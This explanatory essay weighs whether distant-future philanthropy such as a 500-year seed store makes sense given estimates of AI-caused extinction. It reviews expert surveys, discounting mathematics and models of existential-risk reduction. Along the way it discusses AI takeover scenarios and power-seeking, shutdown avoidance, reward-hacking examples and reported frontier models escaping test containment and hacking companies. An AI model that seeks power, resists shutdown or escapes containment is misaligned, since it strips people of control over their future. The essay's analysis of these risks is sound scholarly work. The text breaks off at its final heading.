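# Does planning for the long-run future make sense if advanced AI could end human civilisation?

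## The case for thinking long-run planning is pointless

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. People who hold it, and some who don't, put money and work into distant-future projects, which are altruistic projects whose main benefit would come a century or more from now. A donor with a million dollars might have to choose between two proposals. The first is a cold store of crop seeds, meant to last 500 years, from which farmers could recover varieties wiped out by disease or neglect. The second is research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The donor prefers the seed store but worries that AI could end human civilisation by 2060, leaving no farmers to use it.

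The worry applies to far more than seeds. Superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, does not exist yet, but some of the people working towards it think it could kill everyone. Spelled out, the sceptical argument about long-run planning runs like this:

1. Superintelligence may well end human civilisation within decades.
2. A distant-future project pays off only if human civilisation lasts until the benefit falls due.
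3. So the expected value of a distant-future project is small.
4. Some other use of the same money or work has a higher expected value.
5. So the effort belongs there.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are the premises. People tend to leave line 4 unstated, though it is not obvious. Most of what a longtermist hopes to gain from work on AI risk also lies in the far future, in the centuries after the danger has passed, so a high risk of catastrophe might reduce the value of both of the donor's options.

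Each line has its own test:

- Premise 1 stands or falls with the estimates and doubts below.
- Premise 2 depends on what AI systems would do with the planet and its people ("What an AI takeover would leave of the future") and on whether anyone else could use what a project leaves behind ("Work meant for a future that humans do not direct"). A project can also fail in a world that survives, through washing out: its effects fade until the far future is as it would have been without it ("Which projects keep their effect once superintelligence arrives").
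- Line 3 is a matter of arithmetic ("How a chance of catastrophe discounts a distant benefit"). The main inputs are the hazard rate, which is the probability per year or per century that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and the discount rate, the yearly rate at which one marks down a future benefit against a present one.
- Premise 4 turns partly on the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there ("Whether a higher risk makes reducing it worth more"), and partly on timing ("Whether altruists should spend now or save").
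- The step to line 5 assumes that expected value is the only thing that counts ("Reasons to plan that do not depend on the size of the future").

### Expected value and the size of the future

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the seed collection would save 1,000 lives in 2526 if there are people around to plant it, and none otherwise. If the survival probability (the chance that no civilisation-ending catastrophe has happened by a given date) is 90%, the expected value is 900 lives. At 30% it is 300, and at 1% it is 10. These numbers are invented, but they show roughly how strong premise 1 has to be. A single one-in-ten danger reduces the value of the seeds by a tenth, and few people would call the remainder small. For line 3 to follow, "may well" has to mean a probability much higher than one in ten,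 or the danger has to recur century after century.

Longtermism relies on the same multiplication. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across the reachable stars could hold so many lives that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of never getting there by one percentage point would be worth delaying the expansion by more than ten million years. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill went further in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), arguing that the far future is the most important moral priority. They reason that the expected number of future people is far larger than the number alive today, and that some actions today would predictably make those later lives better or more likely.

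A sceptic can accept all of this ethics, including that trillions of future people would matter as much as anyone alive, and still doubt that those people will exist. The doubt comes from longtermists' own views, because many of them, when pressed to name the existential risks, put AI first for this century, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

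Newspapers tend to confuse extinction, existential catastrophe and AI takeover. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. The usual suspected cause is misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not want.

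A September 2026 report confuses human extinction with an AI takeover. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, as fearing "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That describes a takeover, which need not kill anyone.

For the seeds the difference matters a great deal, so it helps to sort the possible futures by who is left and who is in charge:

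- **(A)** No superintelligence arrives within the project's horizon (500 years, for the seeds), and people are still here.
- **(B)** Superintelligence arrives and people direct it.
- **(C)** AI systems take over and humans stay alive.
- **(D)** AI systems take over and humans are extinct.
- **(E)** Humans are extinct and no AI system succeeds them.

Outcomes B, C and D all include the transition, the period in which superintelligence arrives and comes to do most of the world's work and decision-making. B does not guarantee a good future, since a small group could use obedient machines to cause lock-in, in which values, institutions or power relations become fixed for a very long time. E includes an engineered plague or a nuclear war, even one that AI helped to start, and the odd case of an AI system that kills everybody and then breaks down. A successor is whatever directs events after humans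 no longer do. It is an AI system in C and D, but in E it might be another species evolved on Earth or an alien civilisation, or there might be none.

EA Forum's *Long-term future* summarises an older classification by Bostrom, which sorts possible futures by how far humanity develops: early extinction, a plateau at some level of technology, repeated collapse and recovery, or an advance so great that the result is hardly recognisable as human. This classification is less useful here because an AI takeover that leaves people alive has no clear place in it.

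### How likely, according to whom

The most quoted number comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. The group asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it combines D, the worse versions of C and any part of E that AI causes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the 2023 results for the 1,321 people who got this wording. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

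AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. About one in ten of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from the quartiles (1%, 10% and 25%) that the field can't agree on anything. That seems a fair reading, since a median of 10% doesn't mean that researchers agree on 10%.

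The 10% median in the AI Impacts survey is a probability of death or disempowerment, and the answers don't show how respondents divided it between the two. People nevertheless repeat it as the chance that everyone dies. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Asking language models for a second opinion doesn't help much. Kauk put the survey question to 241 of them and got a median of 10.0%, with far less spread than among the humans, but 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

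Researchers who speak to the press more often mean literal extinction, and they attach different conditions to their estimates. They volunteered these figures, so they are not a representative sample. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the risk above 10% within a decade. It also reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%, with no period stated, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate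 and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Nate Soares, MIRI's president, puts the risk above 50% for the next decade and has stopped paying into his retirement account, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sought a range of opinion when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate.

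### How soon

Premise 1 also puts the danger within decades, and here too the answer depends on the exact question. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Survey respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2047 in 2023, and by 2042 in December 2024. But when the survey asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, Portfolio reports. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and the survey team is not sure why their dates are 56 years apart.

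The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on past forecasting questions) about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its definition is looser in most respects than AI Impacts' milestone, because it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. The system must be on sale and must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

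The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In the same round, held in April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the hours a skilled human would need. The group medians ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. A model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes before the round had closed.

Much shorter forecasts were circulating by November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, now seems due in 2027. The main new evidence was a report by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, which found that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because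 of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the finding. Even among people who fear a takeover, the usual guess is still a few years rather than a few months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates and none looks especially reliable.

None of these milestones is superintelligence, which could follow quickly or slowly. But the disagreement over dates hardly matters for the seeds, because both 2027 and 2098 fall in the first 75 years of a 500-year project. Outcome A therefore looks unlikely on nearly any of these forecasts. The dates matter much more for the donor's other option, since AI-risk research has to be finished before the AI that poses the risk arrives.

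### Doubts about the first premise

Some critics challenge the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts framed its question in 2023. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate it. Wording can affect the answers, though. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey on existential risk in which a change of phrasing moved the respondents' estimate by a factor of 750,000. That was a different poll, but it is a reason to be wary of multiplying by such numbers.

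AI researchers also seem less worried about extinction when nobody prompts them to consider it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of free-text answers and finds that their worries were mostly immediate and social. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio says, this doesn't refute AI Impacts, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

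Others think the danger is overblown. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismisses the idea of an unstoppable AI takeover and worries more about a few companies or governments controlling AI. IBTimes UK also mentions a RAND Corporation analysis, which found that AI could threaten extinction only if it had four separate abilities, and that the danger would grow slowly enough for people to respond.

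Thorstad's June 2026 paper has the most careful version of the doubt. He starts from Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument about the period to 2070. Carlsmith argues that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, this will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

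The steps about alignment and power-seeking depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as resources or staying switched on, are useful for almost any end. Thorstad separates three claims that go by this name. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue it. The third, which the argument requires, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

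The standard explanation for why AI systems would be so much less scrupulous is that training goes wrong, and there are real examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began hoarding the keys. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials, it refused for the right reasons.

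This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. A model's answers to ethical questions are thin evidence of how an agent will act during a task. TVW mentions reports of frontier models that broke out of containment during tests and hacked real companies, and those models could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking. Still, Thorstad is right that no known failure, including these break-ins, comes close to world conquest.

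Thorstad's objections to the mathematics are stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model, states that leave an agent more options give it more power, meaning that it is better placed to collect reward under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so under most shufflings an agent does better to avoid it. Thorstad answers that an agent could want to stay switched on without wanting to disempower anybody. He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, say) that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would enter and stay. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. A result about shuffled rewards is also weak evidence about any agent that has been trained.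 Swapping the values Thorstad puts on helping an old lady across the street and on robbing her would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is close to being one.

These objections show that two leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fall short of proof, but not that the probability is low, and Thorstad doesn't estimate it. Premise 1 only claims that disaster "may well" happen, so someone who puts the probability at 10% could accept all his objections, lower their estimate to 5%, and still accept the premise. His objections also address only AI that seeks power for itself, not people who use AI to make a plague (outcome E).

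If Thorstad is right, though, the seeds regain most of the value they lost under the sceptical argument, while the AI research loses much of its point. He suggests that the donor's money might then do more good against poverty, disease or climate change, and the seeds would have to compete with those causes.

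## How a chance of catastrophe discounts a distant benefit

The seed store saves its 1,000 lives only if somebody is around in 2526 to plant the seeds, so the donor needs the survival probability up to that year, which follows from the hazard rate. With a steady hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999. For two years it is 0.999 × 0.999, and for 200 years it is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 0.82.

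Real hazards rise and fall. Let h(t) be the hazard at time t and S(t) the survival probability up to then. In a short interval dt, a civilisation that still exists has a chance h(t)dt of ending, so S(t) falls by h(t)S(t)dt. Since S starts at 1, this gives

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of each year's hazard. For 200 years at 0.1% it is 0.2, and exp(−0.2) is 0.82 again. The same formula covers a danger that lasts only a few years. For example, a 20% chance of catastrophe during the transition adds −ln(0.8), or 0.22, to the cumulative hazard for any date after the transition. If a benefit is worth B at time T, but nothing if catastrophe comes first, its expected value is B × S(T).

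### Extinction in the Ramsey rule

Economists use S(T) as one part of a larger discount. When a government weighs a cost today against extra consumption T years from now, the standard rate for marking down the later consumption comes from a growth model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as its owner gets richer, and δ is the discount rate on welfare itself. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, a 2023 report for a charity evaluator, combines them in a short derivation. Suppose that one more unit of consumption adds c^(−η) of welfare for someone who already consumes c. If consumption grows by a factor of exp(gT) over a time T, the extra unit does exp(−ηgT) times as much good for the later, richer person as it would today. Discounting later welfare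 multiplies that by exp(−δT), which gives exp(−(δ + ηg)T).

The chance of catastrophe enters the discount rate through δ, which usually combines the hazard rate with pure impatience, meaning that welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. The Green Book, the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, has a separate term L for catastrophe. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the British rule as r = δ + L + μg, where μ is equivalent to η. The total is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and declines after that. If it stayed at 3.5%, a benefit 200 years away would keep about a thousandth of its value, whereas a hazard of 0.1% a year alone would leave 82%. So most of an ordinary discount comes from impatience and growth. The growth term applies to money. A death from famine in 2526 would be just as bad if people were richer by then, so the donor can leave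 ηg out when valuing the seeds.

Many philosophers and economists also reject impatience, arguing that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about their suffering. They can still discount for extinction, because this gives future people full weight and only allows for the chance that they will never exist. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves describes the standard framework, in which a planner multiplies the welfare at each date by a weight and adds up the results. If the planner has no impatience and civilisation will end at some unknown date, the right weight is S(t), the probability that civilisation survives to date t, and the sum is the expected total of undiscounted welfare.

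Nicholas Stern took this approach in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. His δ stood for the probability of human extinction and was 0.1% a year, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century. Rethink Priorities reproduces a table in which one economist, Scott, put the risk of a society's total destruction at 1% a year in both 1977 and 1989, which implies a 63% chance per century. Other entries use the yearly death rate of individuals in Britain or India. That seems the wrong quantity for a distant benefit, since the people who would receive it haven't been born yet.

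Stern's critics mostly objected that he didn't discount for impatience. William Nordhaus, an economist who builds climate models, argued in 2007 that near-zero discounting has "completely absurd" results, because it would justify giving up a large part of today's income for a minute improvement in the far future. Suppose a payment today would raise everyone's consumption by 0.1% in every year from 2226 on, for as long as people exist. With η = 1, a constant population and Stern's 0.1% hazard, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption. Rethink Priorities answers that including a term for catastrophe in the rate removes such results, but that depends on the term's size. At 1.4% a year, the figure GiveWell uses, the justified sacrifice drops to 0.4%, but Stern's 0.1% is also a term for catastrophe, and it still justifies the 56% sacrifice. Someone who thinks extinction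 is unlikely has to accept the large sacrifice or find another reason to discount.

In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) argue that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to Hume that allows people to care more about those close to them. They think most of the world's public probably sees later generations this way. This helps the sceptic about long-run planning less than it might seem. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who has defended a version of the idea based on kinship, told Rethink Priorities that it can't support a constant yearly discount rate. The rate has to fall over time, and the weight on future people has to level out above zero. This makes sense because a descendant 500 years away is hardly more of a stranger than one 400 years away.

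Economists disagree about the rate of pure time preference over horizons of more than a century. In a 2018 survey of over 200 experts by Drupp and colleagues, which Rethink Priorities summarises, the most common answer was zero (38% of respondents), the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. Rethink Priorities suspects that some respondents who answered above zero were thinking of the risk of extinction.

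### A benefit 200 years away

The survival probabilities below are calculated by adding different amounts of AI risk to Stern's background hazard of 0.1% a year, with impatience set to zero. They are for a benefit 200 years away and for the seeds at 500 years.

| Risk added to 0.1% a year | Survival to 200 years | Survival to 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.607 |
| A single 20% AI risk | 0.655 | 0.485 |
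| A single 90% AI risk | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| A 20% risk every 30 years | 0.185 | 0.015 |

The last row spreads each 20% risk evenly over its 30 years, or 0.74% a year. If the risk fell only in years 30, 60 and so on up to 180, the 200-year figure would be 0.21.

A one-time risk reduces the expected value of a later benefit by the same proportion however far away the benefit is. Adding a single 20% AI risk cuts the expected number of lives the seeds save from 607 to 485. A recurring risk compounds, so the reduction grows with the wait. Moving a benefit from year 200 to year 500 cuts its expected value by about a quarter in each of the first three rows and by 92% in the last.

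If the 10% median from AI Impacts' latest survey is treated as a one-off risk, a benefit 200 years away keeps 74% of its value. A one-off risk would have to be about 88% to leave less than a tenth of the value, which is higher than the estimates quoted earlier from Nate Soares, Marcus Williams and the Chalmers professors. A recurring 20% risk reduces the value of a benefit 200 years away nearly as much as a one-off 90% risk, and reduces it much more at 500 years. The danger might recur if each generation invented something as risky as superintelligence, though under the time of perils hypothesis it will not ("Whether a higher risk makes reducing it worth more").

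### When nobody knows the hazard

The table treats the hazard as known. Suppose instead that the donor thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, and that whichever rate is correct applies for all 200 years. The probability of surviving the 200 years is 0.819 at the lower rate and 0.018 at the higher one, so the expected chance of survival is the mean of the two, 0.42. A constant hazard of about 0.44% a year would give the same result. Averaging the two hazard rates and discounting at 1.05% would give 0.12, less than a third of the correct figure.

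The effective rate also falls as the horizon gets longer. For the same pair of hazards, it is 0.96% a year over 20 years and 0.24% a year over 500. The rate falls even though neither hazard changes, because civilisations with the 2% hazard mostly die out early. A civilisation that survives to year 200 has about a 98% chance of being one with the 0.1% hazard, so that hazard largely determines the discount rate from then on.

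The argument comes from Weitzman (1998), *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which applied it to interest rates. Because nobody can know what return capital will earn centuries from now, Weitzman showed that, in a well-defined sense, one should use the lowest possible rate for the most distant part of any investment. The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle is that the same uncertainty pushes the effective rate towards the highest possible one if one compares projects by their expected value at the end date instead of today. Freeman (2010) supported Weitzman by proving that the end-date rule can lead a planner to reject projects that would increase expected welfare. The puzzle doesn't arise for hazards, because no money is earning interest and the chance of survival is just the average of the chances under each hypothesis.

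A more important condition for the donor is that the low hazard must persist. If the hazard were reset at random to 0.1% or 2% each year, every civilisation would get a mixture of good and bad years, and the effective rate would be the full 1.05%. So the donor has to give some credence to the risk staying low for centuries, not just to its being low now.

Many people who worry about AI are unsure whether they face one dangerous transition or a long series of them. Equal credence in the single 20% risk and the recurring one gives a survival probability of 0.42 at 200 years and 0.25 at 500, and nearly all of the 0.25 comes from the single-risk case. A sceptic would have to be very confident that the danger recurs to get a much lower figure. But an expected value that depends so heavily on the optimistic case is fragile. In a later paper on climate change, Weitzman found that an infinitesimal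 probability of a near-zero rate of time preference can make the expected harm very large. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so a planner who relies on one could justify almost anything.

### Which decisions the factor changes

A low survival probability doesn't always affect the choice between projects. Suppose a second charity offers the donor an archive of engineering manuals that would save 600 lives in 2526, again only if people are still around. The seeds would save 1,000 expected lives to the archive's 600 if survival is certain, and 10 to the archive's 6 if its probability is 1%. The probability cancels out of the comparison because both projects would save lives in the same year and in the same outcomes.

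AI risk can change which of two projects is better when one benefit comes before the AI transition and the other after it. A project that would save 1,000 lives in 200 years has a higher expected benefit than a health programme that saves 300 lives this decade if the survival probability is above 0.3. The project would save an expected 655 lives with a single 20% AI risk, 185 with a recurring one, and 82 with a single 90% risk, so it is better than the health programme only in the first case. If both benefits come after the transition, a single AI risk reduces them by the same proportion and can't change their order. The choice between a 200-year project and a 500-year one therefore depends on the background hazard and on whether AI risk recurs, and hardly at all on how dangerous the transition is.

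The factor also matters when one project needs human survival and another doesn't. S(T) differs between projects because the relevant hazard covers only the events that would cancel a given project's benefit. Suppose the 20% AI risk is split equally between human extinction (outcome D) and a takeover that leaves people alive (outcome C). If the people in C could still plant the seeds, the AI risk multiplies the value of the seeds by 0.9 instead of 0.8. A project that could benefit a non-human successor might be discounted even less.

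The formula doesn't fit the donor's other option, research on controlling AI, because that research is meant to change h(t). Greaves points out that the standard framework takes the size of the population as given. Using the framework to value preventing extinction requires a further ethical view, total utilitarianism, on which extra lives add value.

### How charity evaluators have handled it

Charity evaluators face the same problem over decades instead of centuries. GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities in poor countries, discounts future income gains by 4% a year. An internal note by GiveWell (2020) breaks this down into 1.7% for rising incomes, 0.9% for benefits that compound, such as better nutrition, and 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy stops the benefit from arriving. GiveWell adds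 nothing for impatience. The 1.4% was one researcher's judgment, and an earlier GiveWell note put it at about 0.5%.

Other organisations have used very different numbers. Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, suggested 2.3%, of which pandemics made up 1 percentage point and AI only 0.1. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, told Rethink Priorities that it would generally apply a hazard of 0.225% a year for horizons beyond 25 years. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, told a reader that a one-in-six existential risk over a century comes to about 0.2% a year. The organisation had instead adopted the Green Book's 3.5% because it was easy to justify.

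Both the one-in-six risk and SoGive's AI figure come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the AI risk at 10% over a century. Converting this to 0.1% a year assumes that the danger is the same in every decade. If all of it falls in the next 20 years, the risk is about 0.5% a year during those years and zero afterwards. Both assumptions give the same discount for a benefit due in 2126, but different discounts for deworming treatments, whose main benefit is higher earnings over the following decades. Applying 0.1% a year beyond the first century would also count a one-off risk twice.

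*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) argued that the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that radically changes the world, was exactly the kind of major change the 1.4% should cover. It used two forecasts available at the time. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of TAI by 2040 at 50%, and AI Impacts' 2022 survey had a median of 2059. Assuming the same probability each year, the essay solved (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 for Cotra's date and got 3.8% a year, while the survey's date gave 1.9%. With other risks included, it suggested that GiveWell's overall rate might be 7% or 5%, which would reduce the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by about 45% or 19%. The later AI Impacts median of 2042, counted from 2026, gives 4.2% a year by the same method.

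These are probabilities that TAI arrives, though, and its arrival need not cancel a benefit. A commenter on the essay replied that the poorest countries might feel little effect for years, and that saving a child's life could be worth more if the child lived to see better medicine. The commenter would discount the benefits of life-saving charities only for extinction or global catastrophe. The author agreed that slower change would weaken the conclusion. If one arrival in five ended in catastrophe, an arrival rate of 4.2% a year would mean a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 0.8%. The value of deworming depends more on whether TAI arrives, because higher earnings lose much of their value if everyone dies or if everyone becomes rich.

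GiveWell discounts health benefits less than income, if at all. Its 2020 note said that it didn't discount the deaths its charities prevent. But Joshi mentions a 0.5% rate for future deaths averted in GiveWell's model of one charity, New Incentives, and by 2023 Rethink Priorities described GiveWell as discounting health benefits for temporal uncertainty alone. Joshi thought in 2022 that GiveWell was applying the catastrophe term inconsistently, since a child saved from malaria gains less if humanity dies out five years later. For a child who would otherwise live another 60 years, a 0.2% annual risk of a fatal catastrophe reduces the expected gain to about 57 years, and a 1.4% risk reduces it to 41.

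In the 2023 review, Rethink Priorities recommended keeping the catastrophe term at 1.4%, with low confidence, and raising the total discount rate from 4% to 4.3% because of faster expected growth. The essay on timelines had also recommended that GiveWell use a probability distribution over discount rates, as Weitzman's argument requires, but Rethink Priorities and GiveWell had agreed to leave that out of the review. Three evaluations of the review appeared in January 2026. In their summary, Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report a criticism that could matter more than the choice between 4% and 4.3%. GiveWell applies its 4% rate to percentage gains in income, which is equivalent to a rate of more than 7% for gains of a fixed amount of money, because a fixed sum is a shrinking share of a growing income.

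AI has since become an explicit reason for at least one large funder to spend sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the rise from $175 million mainly to the prospect of more donations in later years, and secondarily to rapid progress in AI. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health aid, so money for bed nets does more good before that happens. This argument doesn't involve extinction. In that future, plenty of people would be alive in 2526 to plant the donor's seeds, but they might not need them.

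## Whether a higher risk makes reducing it worth more

The sceptical argument implies that the donor should fund research on controlling AI instead of the seed store. A sceptic who is also a longtermist would defend this choice by pointing to the enormous number of future lives that an AI catastrophe would prevent. But if humanity survives AI, something else could still wipe it out a century later, before most of those people are born.

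Toby Ord devised a simple model of this problem, and Tom Adamczewski and David Thorstad extended it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* presents the fullest version and concludes that believing existential risk is high usually weakens the case for reducing it, which surprised many longtermists.

### The same risk in every century

Suppose that each century of human existence has value v, that each carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. People survive n centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

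v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4v, so the whole human future is worth only as much as four centuries like this one. At 0.1% a century, it comes to 999v.

Now suppose the donor's research cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. A civilisation that gets through has this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. So the research gains

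fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 20% or 2%. With a higher risk the research is more likely to be what saves humanity, but humanity then has less time left to enjoy it, and the two effects cancel exactly. The gain also can't exceed v, the value of a single century.

The pessimist's case is even weaker if we measure the cut in percentage points, because the same cut is then worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk r by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

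Later centuries might be much better or more populous than this one, so Thorstad tries several kinds of growth, each with a 10% cut in this century's risk. At a risk of 20% a century, the cut is worth 0.5v if the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed. It is worth 4.5v if value rises with the square of that number, and 60.5v if it rises with the cube, which might describe a civilisation expanding through space in all directions. These gains are larger than without growth, but at a risk of 0.2% a century they would be 50v, 49,950v and about 75 million v. The faster value grows, the more a high risk reduces what the cut is worth, because it makes the more valuable later centuries less likely to be reached.

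Longer-lasting protection doesn't help much either. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. Permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, would be worth only 0.56v, and it is hard to imagine anything the donor could fund that would still reduce risk in a million years.

### A danger that ends

The time of perils hypothesis changes these results. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later century. (Stern's 0.1% was per year, a rate a hundred times higher.) A civilisation that survives this century has v plus a future worth 999v. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. The gain is 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays the same in every century.

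For a perilous period of N centuries, with a later risk that makes the safe future worth V, Thorstad derives a gain of

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) V

The first term is small, because it can't exceed v. The second is the chance that people survive this century because of work done in it, and then survive the rest of the perilous period, multiplied by the value of the future they would then have. The table uses a 20% risk during the period and a 10% cut in risk this century.

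| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The gains are large only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the later risk were Stern's 9.5% a century, the gain would shrink from 20v to 0.21v. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. Precautions make sense for the one whose danger lasts a weekend, but the one whose danger lasts a year would do better to enjoy the next few days.

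How long the danger lasts therefore determines whether a higher risk makes reducing it worth more. If the danger ends with this century, the gain rises in proportion to the risk, from 20v at 20% to 50v at 50%. If it lasts five centuries, the same increase in risk lowers the gain from 8.3v to 3.2v, because humanity would probably die out in a later century anyway. As a rule of thumb, the gain is largest when the risk per century is about 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts.

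### The same hypothesis rescues distant projects

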